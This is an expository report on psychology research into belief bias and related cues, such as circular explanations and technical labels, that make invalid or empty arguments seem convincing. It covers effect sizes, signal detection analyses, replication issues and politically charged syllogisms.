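# Reasoning effects that make flawed arguments feel sound to human evaluators

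## How people judge arguments and how such judgements are tested

For over a century, psychologists have studied how people judge the reasons an argument offers for its conclusion. People can tell good reasoning from bad, though imperfectly, but their judgements also depend on things that have no bearing on the reasoning, such as whether they already believe the conclusion, how easy the text is to read, and whether it mentions the brain. In this report, an evaluator is a person who rates, accepts or rejects an argument or explanation. A cue is a feature that evaluators respond to, whether or not it indicates the argument's quality.

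A response to a cue can be called a mistake only if there is a standard of argument quality that does not depend on what people find convincing. Logic provides such a standard for deductive arguments.

### Validity, soundness and believability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity depends on an argument's form, so an argument with absurd premises can be valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so every toaster is a time-travel device. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were true. The article also gives an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion were all true during John Paul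 II's papacy: every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope. It is invalid because someone who is not a pope, such as a Swiss Guard, could also live at the Vatican.

Believability depends only on whether the conclusion fits what the evaluator already takes to be true. The standard example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion is a syllogism from a 1989 paper by Markovits and Nantel, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reuses: all flowers have petals; all roses have petals; so all roses are flowers. Many people call this valid, but it is not, because the premises place flowers and roses among the things with petals and leave open whether the two groups overlap. The flaw is easier to see with different nouns: all dogs have lungs; all cats have lungs; so all cats are dogs.

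| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All tigers are mammals; no mammal has scales; so no tiger has scales | All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so every toaster is a time-travel device |
| Invalid | All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; so all roses are flowers | All dogs have lungs; all cats have lungs; so all cats are dogs |

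Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Experiments on it include valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions, so that researchers can separate the effect of logic on people's judgements from the effect of belief.

The tiger argument comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which presents it as sound. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it is unsound because its second premise is false: pangolins are mammals with scales. A reader who knows that tigers have no scales has little reason to stop and check. The example also shows that a flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false. Someone who accepts the roses argument is wrong about the argument but still ends up with a true belief about roses.

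Experimenters measure convincingness, meaning how readily evaluators accept an argument or how highly they rate it. Some studies ask evaluators to judge an argument "valid" or "invalid". Others use a confidence scale, from very sure the argument is invalid to very sure it is valid, or ask how satisfying an explanation is. These questions are not interchangeable, because a person can find an explanation satisfying without judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

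### Explanations that go in a circle

Much of the evidence concerns explanations, and validity is a poor standard for judging them. Researchers usually ask whether an explanation supplies a mechanism, meaning a reason why the phenomenon happens. A circular explanation does not, because it only restates the finding in other words.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, reprint a good and a bad explanation of the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves. This looks like an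 answer, but it only repeats part of the finding, that people misjudge what others know.

People do notice that an explanation is circular when nothing hides it. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, wrote three versions of each of 24 explanations. One gave a real cause (alcohol promotes cancer because its metabolic products damage DNA). One was openly circular (because it is a substance that promotes cancer). The third hid the circularity behind a technical label (because it is a carcinogen), although "carcinogen" means a substance that promotes cancer. Students rated how satisfactory each explanation was from 1 to 7. In Chile the openly circular version averaged about 3.2, the label 4.1 and the real cause 5.5; in Russia the figures were 2.7, 4.5 and 5.5. The label added no information, but it closed a good part of the gap in ratings between the openly circular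 explanation and the real one.

Aslanov and Guerra also expected the label to work less well on students who could pick out its definition, since those students knew enough to notice the circularity. They found no such difference, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Their simulations showed that even 100 participants in each country would have given them at most a 24% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. Some researchers favour a more charitable explanation of the effect of labels in general, which could also apply to these ratings. They suggest that people take a category name as a sign that others know more about the category, or that there is a common cause to find. On this reading, the students were responding to a hint that is sometimes useful.

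### Why evaluators rely on cues

Few readers can check every step of an argument, because they lack the time, the training, or access to the facts in the premises. Instead, they look for fairly crude signs that usually go with good arguments. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, review findings that people favour explanations that are longer, list more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. They conclude that people's feeling of having understood an explanation often does not match its accuracy.

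These habits are often reasonable. People who understand a subject can usually say more about it than people who don't, and an argument whose conclusion contradicts everything the reader knows probably does contain a mistake. Trippas and colleagues grant that relying on prior belief works well in many circumstances. It works badly when the beliefs are wrong, or when the task is to judge an argument's form, as it may be in a court of law.

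A cue helps readers judge arguments only while it is more common in good arguments than in bad ones. Suppose half of the explanations a reader meets are good, and technical detail appears in 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 explanations, 40 good ones and 20 bad ones contain the detail, so a reader who trusts detailed explanations is right two times in three. If someone then adds the same detail to every explanation, only half of the detailed explanations are good, and a reader who still trusts them is right half the time.

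Experimenters break the link between a feature and quality by adding the feature equally to good and bad items. Any remaining change in ratings is then due to the feature alone. This method works only if the added material is irrelevant, and critics can always argue that it improved the explanation in a way the experimenters missed. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge this objection to earlier work on irrelevant science, even though experts had checked that the added language explained nothing.

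### How large an effect is

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If explanations with some feature average 4.4 on a seven-point scale, those without it average 4.0, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, then d = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. Small samples make d slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 40 people, this lowers d by about 2%.

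A quarter of a standard deviation means little to most readers, but it converts to a probability. Draw at random one rating of an item with the feature and one of an item without it. On average the first is higher by 0.25 standard deviations. Because the variances of two independent draws add, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the item with the feature comes out ahead is therefore

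Φ(g / √2) = Φ(0.25 / 1.414) = Φ(0.177) ≈ 0.57,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. So g = 0.25 means that a random item with the feature outscores a random item without it about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. At g = 0.5 the figure is 64%, and at 0.8 it is 71%.

The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling an effect size (d) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) repeats his comparison of a small effect with the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the benchmarks arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same literature. Even an effect of d = 0.1 would matter if it were a reliable reduction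 in suicides.

The conversion to a percentage also assumes bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. In simulations in *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026), d stayed accurate when the data were skewed or one group varied more than the other, but the probability derived from it did not. Ratings on a seven-point scale cluster at the ends and often tie, so 57% is better read as g restated as a percentage than as a forecast of the share of comparisons an item will win.

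A study's design also affects its results. In a between-subjects design, some people see the version with the feature and others see the version without it. In a within-subjects design, the same people rate both kinds. Väth and colleagues used a within-subjects design in their online study, where each participant read about four different phenomena, one for each combination of good or bad explanation and added or absent neuroscience. Comparing each person's ratings with their own other ratings accounts for some raters being more generous or harsh than others, and the study needs fewer people to detect a given difference. However, participants who see both kinds may notice the contrast and guess what the study is about, whereas readers outside the laboratory usually see only one version.

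Effect sizes from between-subjects and within-subjects designs are not always comparable. Lakens shows that the same one-point difference between two averages accounts for 26% of the variation if the scores come from different people and 71% if they come from the same people.

### Whether an effect is real

A replication tests the same question again with independent evidence. A direct replication stays as close as possible to the original materials and procedure, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis by a different approach. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, since the new method may be at fault, but a successful one shows that the effect extends beyond the original materials. The distinction between the two types is not sharp. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the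 replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, point out that no replication is exact, and ask whether a repeat of a 2009 study about President Obama should use Obama again or the current president.

Their own project retested findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the original direction, and the share was the same among the 58 psychology papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which corresponds roughly to a fall in d from 0.5 to 0.2. In an earlier project covering 28 psychology studies, the median d fell more steeply, from 0.60 to 0.15, according to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*. With that drop, the chance that a random person from the group with the higher average outscores a random person from the other group falls from 66% to 54%.

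Much of the shrinkage probably comes from publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. In a small study with 20 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.25, every significant result in the right direction from a study of that size overstates the effect by a factor of at least 2.5, and a reader who sees only the significant results cannot tell that they are inflated.

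One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data. A preregistered replication repeats an earlier study under that rule. Researchers still change their plans, but readers can see where. Väth and colleagues planned for 1,000 participants, stopped at 584 for lack of time, and analysed 430, including some who had not finished all four ratings. They disclosed each departure and reran the analysis on only those who had finished, which made no noticeable difference.

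The other remedy is to correct the published record statistically, but it is less clear how far this can be trusted. Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies and inherit their biases. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* reports that large replications by several laboratories, accepted by journals before the results were known, find effects about a third the size of those in meta-analyses of the same effects. Yet an investigation of 433 psychological meta-analyses, cited in *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, found that correcting for publication bias lowered the estimates only a little. The two findings need not conflict, because laboratories may choose to repeat effects that already look doubtful. Where a large preregistered study exists, it is better evidence than a corrected estimate, which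 is still based on selectively published studies.

A result that replicates can still mislead, because the original study and its replication may share the same flaw, as Tyner and colleagues note. This is a risk in research on explanations, where laboratories borrow one another's items. For example, the online study by Väth and colleagues reused, with some editing, the 18 phenomena from the first experiments on irrelevant neuroscience. If the original result depended on something unusual about those phenomena, repeating them would not reveal it.

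Four tests of robustness follow, and they apply to every effect on evaluators:

- Repetition by other laboratories: researchers other than the discoverers have found the effect again.
- Preregistration: at least some of those researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in public beforehand.
- Size after correction for publication bias: the effect is still large enough to matter once the estimate allows for missing negative results.
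- Range of materials and outcomes: the effect appears with different texts and topics, and on more than one kind of judgement.

An advantage such as 57 to 43 makes little difference to one person reading one argument, but it can matter more to an optimizer. An optimizer is any process that produces many arguments and keeps, or learns from, those that evaluators rate most convincing. A campaign office that tests forty leaflets on voters and prints the best-rated one is an optimizer, even if no one there knows why that leaflet won.

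## Belief bias: believable conclusions make invalid arguments look valid

Psychologists have studied belief bias since the 1920s, but many early experiments were weak. Some had badly worded problems, and others asked people to rate both the believability and the validity of arguments in the same session, so one rating could influence the other. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, set out to fix these faults, and most later research copies their design.

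### The cigarettes experiment

Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980), in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, tested a version of the theory that people reason logically but from premises they have misread. A person who reads "all A are B" often assumes that all B are A as well, a mistake called conversion. Familiar content can prevent this mistake, since nobody infers from "all dogs are animals" that all animals are dogs. An argument's content could therefore change people's answers even if their belief in the conclusion had no effect. In one experiment, the theory accounted for 80% of participants' decisions.

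Evans and colleagues removed this possibility by using only premises that mean the same when reversed. For example, "no cigarettes are inexpensive" means the same as "no inexpensive things are cigarettes", and "some addictive things are inexpensive" means the same as "some inexpensive things are addictive". They also controlled for "atmosphere", a supposed preference for conclusions whose quantifiers ("no", "some") match those of the premises. Every conclusion had the form "some X are not Y", so this preference would favour all of them equally.

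To turn a believable conclusion into an unbelievable one, they swapped its two terms. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is plainly true, while "some cigarettes are not addictive" sounds false. Swapping the terms in the premises as well gave four arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive |
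| Invalid | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive |

The flaw in the invalid arguments is hard to see. The premises of the believable one show that some cigarettes are not addictive. They leave open whether anything other than a cigarette is addictive, so the conclusion doesn't follow, although everyone knows it is true.

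In Experiment 1, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged one argument of each kind, on four different topics. The premises were part of a passage of about 80 words, written like a current affairs article. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the share of "yes" answers in this experiment and the next two.

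| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, 22 of the 24 students accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, the same number that accepted the valid one. Students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief supported the same answer, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

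Experiment 2 tested whether the procedure had caused the effect. One group saw the premises without the surrounding prose, and another did not have to explain its answers. Neither change made a significant difference. For Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues added another type of syllogism and made the instructions stricter. These told participants to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the statements given, and repeated this at the end. Participants still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

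A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so people who rejected such arguments in earlier experiments may have been reacting to an odd premise. Later experimenters avoided this problem by putting a nonsense word in the premises. For example, *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017) includes the argument "No beers are krabbers; some krabbers are drinks; so some drinks are not beers." People have no prior beliefs about krabbers, but they still accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones.

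### How participants explained their answers

Evans and colleagues also recorded some participants thinking aloud while they worked, and the recordings show whether these participants started from the premises or from the conclusion.

| What the participant talked about | Share of recordings | Accepted the invalid, believable argument | Rejected the valid, unbelievable argument |
|---|---|---|---|
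| The conclusion only | about 40% | 73% | 70% |
| The conclusion, then the premises | about 29% | 78% | 48% |
| The premises, then the conclusion | about 26% | 54% | 30% |

People who worked forward from the premises did best, but more than half of their answers to the invalid argument were still wrong when they believed its conclusion. The bias therefore also affects people who reason from the premises, not only those who ignore the task and say whether they agree with the conclusion.

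The recordings are an imperfect guide to what people were thinking, because people can make up an explanation to fit an answer they have already chosen. One sign of this is that those who talked only about the conclusion still did slightly better than belief alone would predict, so the premises had some influence on them that they did not mention.

The results also don't divide people into logical and illogical types, because how someone handled one conflict between logic and belief barely predicted how they handled the next. In Experiment 3, each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second.

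### What might cause the effect

In all three experiments, validity affected people's answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable, although in Experiment 3 this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. In Experiment 1, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but accepted both equally often when it was believable. Most theories of belief bias try to explain this pattern.

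The selective scrutiny account, which Evans and colleagues proposed, is the simplest. It holds that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree. If so, validity should make no difference when the conclusion is believable. This was true in Experiment 1, but in the other two experiments people accepted valid believable arguments 20 to 24 points more often than invalid ones. The recordings are also evidence against the account. The share of people who never got beyond the conclusion should have been much lower when the conclusion was unbelievable, but it fell only from 43% to 38%.

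Under the misinterpreted necessity account, people reason first but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. When the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, people are unsure what to answer and rely on whether they believe the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, compared this account with selective scrutiny. The misinterpreted necessity account predicts that belief will affect invalid arguments like the one about roses but not valid ones. In the 1983 experiments, however, belief changed the acceptance of valid arguments by 24 to 46 points.

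According to mental model theory, people test a conclusion by picturing a situation in which the premises are true. For the roses argument, a reader might picture all the things with petals, with the flowers among them and the roses among the flowers. The conclusion is true in this picture and the reader already believes it, so they don't look for a picture in which it is false. For the argument about dogs, cats and lungs, the same kind of picture would put the cats among the dogs. The reader finds that absurd, looks for another picture, and quickly finds one in which cats and dogs are separate. Looking for another picture can't refute a valid argument, because its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Disbelief should therefore mostly help people catch invalid arguments.

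*Necessity, possibility and belief* (Evans, Handley and Harper, 2001) proposes the selective processing account, in which people start from the conclusion instead. If they believe it, they look for a situation that supports it, and if they don't, they look for one that refutes it. The premises of the roses argument allow both kinds of situation, so people tend to find the kind they look for. The premises of a valid argument allow no refuting situation, so belief should matter less. Later versions of the account also predict a stronger effect in able thinkers, who are better at finding a refutation when they want one.

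All four accounts predict that people will be better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable. Transitive-chain theory, an older rival, predicts the opposite because, in this theory, statements that conflict with what we know are harder to hold in mind and combine.

Evans and colleagues also raised a simpler possibility, that belief may have increased acceptance of the "true" conclusions more than it reduced acceptance of the "false" ones. A separate group had rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale of believability. The "true" ones scored near the top, but the "false" ones averaged only about one point below the middle.

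### Separating discriminability from response bias

All of this assumes that a larger gap in percentage points means better reasoning. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

Suppose every argument gives the evaluator an impression of its strength, which can be written as a number. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The evaluator answers "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The answers then depend on two separate things, discriminability and response bias. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of valid and invalid arguments, in standard deviations. Response bias is the evaluator's general readiness to answer "valid",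 which depends on where the criterion lies.

Put the average invalid argument at 0, the average valid one at d′ and the criterion at τ. If the impressions follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, then

H = Φ(d′ − τ) and F = Φ(−τ),

where H is the share of valid arguments the evaluator accepts and F the share of invalid ones. Undoing Φ on both sides and subtracting removes the criterion:

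d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

For the believable conclusions in Experiment 1, this gives Φ⁻¹(0.92) − Φ⁻¹(0.92) = 1.41 − 1.41 = 0, and for the unbelievable ones, Φ⁻¹(0.46) − Φ⁻¹(0.08) = −0.10 + 1.41 ≈ 1.3. Taken at face value, these values mean that the students could not tell valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but could do so fairly well when it was unbelievable.

These estimates are poor, mainly because so few people took part. If one more student had accepted the valid believable argument and one fewer had accepted the invalid one, d′ would have been 0.58 instead of 0. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.0 for the believable conclusions and ±0.9 for the unbelievable ones. The margin on the difference is about ±1.35, so the true difference could be zero.

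High acceptance rates make it even harder to detect whether people distinguish valid from invalid arguments. People with a d′ of 0.65 who accept 92% of invalid arguments would accept 98% of valid ones. In a group of 24, 22 would accept an invalid argument and 23 or 24 would accept a valid one, a difference that an experiment of this size cannot detect.

Pooling different people's answers also distorts d′. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a d′ of 1. The stricter person accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while the more lenient person accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates, 57% and 28%, give a d′ of 0.76.

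The same calculation gives about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones in Experiment 2, and about 0.9 and 1.6 in Experiment 3. The difference is smaller than in Experiment 1 but in the same direction. These figures also come from pooled answers, so they do not show whether people really reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

### The dispute over whether belief impairs reasoning

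Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, were among the first to challenge the use of percentage points. They used a different model, in which the evaluator either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. In its simplest form, detection has the same probability D for valid and invalid arguments, and someone who fails to detect anything guesses "valid" with probability g. The acceptance rates are then

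H = D + (1 − D)g and F = (1 − D)g,

so H − F = D. On these assumptions the gap in percentage points does measure reasoning, but the assumptions need testing. When Klauer and colleagues applied their model to 22 earlier studies, they concluded that the data were too sparse to decide between the theories. They then ran experiments with richer designs, and the results still suggested that belief affects how well people tell valid from invalid arguments.

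Dube, Rotello and Heit concluded instead in 2010 that belief bias is purely a response bias. They asked participants how confident they were in each answer. With ratings on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid", researchers can first count only the surest "valid" answers as acceptances, then the two surest levels, and so on. Each count gives a pair of values for H and F, and plotting the pairs gives a curve. The points for believable and unbelievable arguments lie on the same curve if belief only moves the criterion, and on different curves if it changes d′. The simple guessing model predicts straight lines, but the plots were curved, as signal detection theory predicts, and a single curve fitted both kinds of argument.

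*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reproduces acceptance rates from one of their experiments that show how percentage points can mislead. Participants accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, a gap of 25 points. With unbelievable conclusions, they accepted 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points. Most of the apparently large advantage in reasoning about unbelievable conclusions disappears when measured by d′, which is 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones.

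Rotello and Heit also describe an experiment that produced the usual pattern with abstract arguments, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. Half the arguments were valid for both groups, but the experimenters told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. The first group said "valid" more often. Rotello and Heit then treated that group's arguments as if they had believable conclusions and the other group's as if they had unbelievable ones. Accuracy was 74% where logic and "belief" agreed and 44% where they conflicted, compared with 77% and 54% with real beliefs. Since the abstract version didn't involve anyone's beliefs, a difference in willingness to say "valid" must be enough to produce such a gap.

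But Dube and colleagues had pooled their participants' answers, which might have hidden a real difference in d′. Trippas and colleagues therefore reanalysed the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies that had collected confidence ratings, a different set from the 22 that Klauer and colleagues examined. Their model gave each person, each study and each form of syllogism its own parameters. Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the ranges of plausible values, 0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83, largely overlapped. The data made it about seven times more credible that the two values were practically equal.

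This is the best evidence available on the question, and it counts against all the main theories in their general form. However, 21 of the 22 studies came from Trippas and his collaborators or from Dube, Heit and Rotello, and 21 used the same 16 forms of syllogism. The studies could therefore have missed a difference that appears only with other forms or other laboratories' procedures.

Another way to remove response bias is to show people two arguments and ask which one is valid. If the two conclusions are equally believable, a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't favor either one. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley, 2014) found no belief bias when participants saw two syllogisms side by side. When participants could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately, and two further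 experiments confirmed this. Whether belief affects the quality of reasoning therefore seems to depend partly on how the arguments are displayed. Readers who can compare two arguments directly may notice structural differences that they would easily miss when looking at one argument at a time.

### A lower threshold or a stronger impression

Even if d′ stays the same, "response bias" may be the wrong name for what belief does. People may demand less of an argument when they believe its conclusion, which would be a shift in the criterion. Or the argument may seem stronger to them, whether or not it is valid.

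Ordinary acceptance rates cannot show whether belief lowers the criterion or makes arguments seem stronger. Suppose that among arguments with unbelievable conclusions, invalid ones have an average strength of 0 and valid ones 0.65, and the criterion is 0.5. The evaluator accepts Φ(−0.5) = 31% of the invalid arguments and Φ(0.15) = 56% of the valid ones. If a believable conclusion lowers the criterion by 0.8, to −0.3, these rates rise to Φ(0.3) = 62% and Φ(0.95) = 83%. If it instead adds 0.8 to the strength of every argument, the averages become 0.8 and 1.45, and with the criterion still at 0.5 the rates are the same 62% and 83%. The rates depend only on the difference between average strength and criterion, so no amount of this data can show which one changed.

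The distinction matters for what the evaluator experiences, but hardly for how many bad arguments get through. On either description, the evaluator in this example accepts twice as many invalid arguments when their conclusions are believable. A flawed argument feels sounder only if belief adds to its perceived strength. If belief instead lowers the evaluator's criterion, the argument feels no better than before, and the evaluator just requires less to accept it.

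Stephens, Dunn and Hayes tried to separate the two explanations by giving different people different arguments. In their 2017 paper, 38 students judged arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, 40 saw only believable conclusions, and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief makes every argument seem stronger, people who see only believable conclusions will get used to this and raise their criterion to match, so the last two groups should accept about the same share of arguments. But the group with believable conclusions accepted more. In their full 2019 journal article, *Belief bias is response bias*, a model of the answers and confidence ratings showed a shift in the criterion and no change in discriminability, whether the same or different people had judged the two kinds of argument. They concluded that people need less evidence to call a syllogism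 valid when they believe its conclusion.

This inference assumes that people adjust their criterion to the arguments they see. People who saw only believable conclusions may instead have kept their everyday standard. In that case, extra strength would also have led them to accept more arguments, and the result would fit both explanations. The experiment makes a moving criterion more plausible but does not rule out the alternative.

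### Differences between people

An average of zero can hide effects that cancel out. Trippas and colleagues checked for such effects in the largest of their 22 studies, in which 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one version, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people must work out how many days 5 workers would need to make 5 widgets. The tempting answer is 5, but the right answer is 100.

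The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who solved none had a d′ of 0.49 and 0.55, respectively. More reflective people reasoned better when they disbelieved the conclusion, as mental model theory predicts. The others reasoned poorly about both kinds and, if anything, slightly worse about unbelievable conclusions, as transitive-chain theory predicts. This pattern comes from a single study, and Trippas and colleagues call it far from clear-cut, but it would explain why large samples show no overall difference.

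In the same analysis, a believable conclusion moved people's judgements towards "valid" by an average of 0.84 standard deviations of argument strength, the same amount as validity itself. A shift of that size is enough to raise an acceptance rate from 50% to 80%. The shift was about 0.64 among reflective people and about 1.04 among the others, so reflection reduced the effect of belief without removing it. Validity had a larger effect relative to belief in both experiments by Stephens and colleagues, where it accounted for about three times as much of the variation in answers as belief did.

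In two other sets of experiments, the effect of belief on accuracy also varied between people. According to Rotello and Heit, an earlier study by Trippas and others found that belief affected accuracy only under certain conditions, such as higher cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time. In the later forced-choice experiments by Trippas, Verde and Handley, the effect depended on cognitive ability and on how inclined people were to think analytically.

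### Whether people sense the flaw anyway

Some psychologists think that people notice a conflict between logic and belief even when they give the wrong answer. In many experiments, people who fall for a misleading problem are slower or less confident than people who answer an easy one. These psychologists take this as a sign of "logical intuition", an unconscious grasp of simple logical rules. If they are right, people would accept a flawed argument with a believable conclusion but feel slightly uneasy about it.

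The evidence that people hesitate over invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which matter most here, has become weaker. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* points out that invalid arguments of the roses type often make up half the problems in these experiments, and that researchers usually average over valid and invalid problems. The average can show hesitation even if people hesitate only when they wrongly reject a valid argument. The paper's subtitle, "All heuristics, no logic", summarizes its conclusion about the invalid problems.

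A related claim is that people like the conclusions of valid arguments better, even when nobody has asked them about logic. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists a 2013 replication of one such study, *Logic feels so good—I like it!*, as mixed. The replication found no overall effect of validity on liking, but in two of its three experiments people liked believable conclusions better than unbelievable or abstract ones. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* reports five preregistered experiments on a later version of the claim. The preference for valid arguments appeared again, but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for surface features of the wording called "atmosphere" cues, which Evans and colleagues had balanced in 1983. Some participants also seemed to be using these cues deliberately, because they had guessed what the experimenters wanted.

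### The replication record

The basic finding, that people accept believable conclusions more often, has come up again and again in independent samples. Stephens and colleagues obtained it with new materials in both of their experiments. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* describes a short version of the task in which participants were right 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 55% when they conflicted. For comparison, it cites figures of 97% and 43% from Evans and colleagues' third experiment. (The acceptance rates in the 1983 paper imply about 92% for the first of these.)

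Results on accuracy are less consistent. In *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, participants judged syllogisms about a normal garden and about an unbelievable "genetic" one. They were right more often about the normal garden (70% against 63%), whereas people in the 1983 experiments were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions. The materials were quite different, and raw accuracy has all the problems described above, but the reversal is another reason not to consider it settled that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions.

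Preregistered evidence for belief bias is limited. No one appears to have published a preregistered direct replication of the 1983 experiments. The closest is a preregistered study in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), which replicated the authors' earlier finding with political syllogisms. Rewarding participants for accuracy did not reduce the bias, just as stricter instructions had not removed it in 1983. A large replication, recorded in FORRT's entry on *Overcoming intuition*, suggests that hard-to-read print does not improve people's logic either.

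Publication bias is unlikely to explain the main effect, which is large and appears in experiments designed to test something else. Four of the 22 studies in the meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues were also unpublished. The narrow range of materials is a more serious limitation. Almost all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked people to judge three-line syllogisms and ignore what they knew about the subject. People get no such instruction in everyday and political arguments, where following it may not always be sensible.

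## Belief in the conclusion as evidence about an argument

People have more at stake in questions such as abortion or gun control than in whether roses are flowers, and they disagree about which conclusions are believable. If belief bias carries over to these questions, the same argument should look valid to one side and invalid to the other.

### Political syllogisms

In the first of three studies in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019), 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 political arguments, eight of which were valid. Half of the arguments had liberal conclusions, such as "abortion is not murder", and the other half had conservative ones, such as "tax increases harm the economy". Participants judged 73% of the arguments correctly. But the more conservative they were, the more readily they accepted conservative conclusions and the less readily liberal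 ones, whether or not the argument was valid.

In the second study, 1,489 people practised on four arguments with immediate feedback and then evaluated four political ones in more conversational language. In one, a judge believes that people may kill any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody may kill a fetus. The argument is invalid because her rule covers only living things that are not persons. Despite the practice, people were right only 53% of the time, and their politics still affected their answers.

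The third study used a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives. The effect was smaller and appeared only for arguments with conservative conclusions. Both sides did equally well on arguments without political content. Gampa and colleagues describe the effects across the three studies as modest but persistent.

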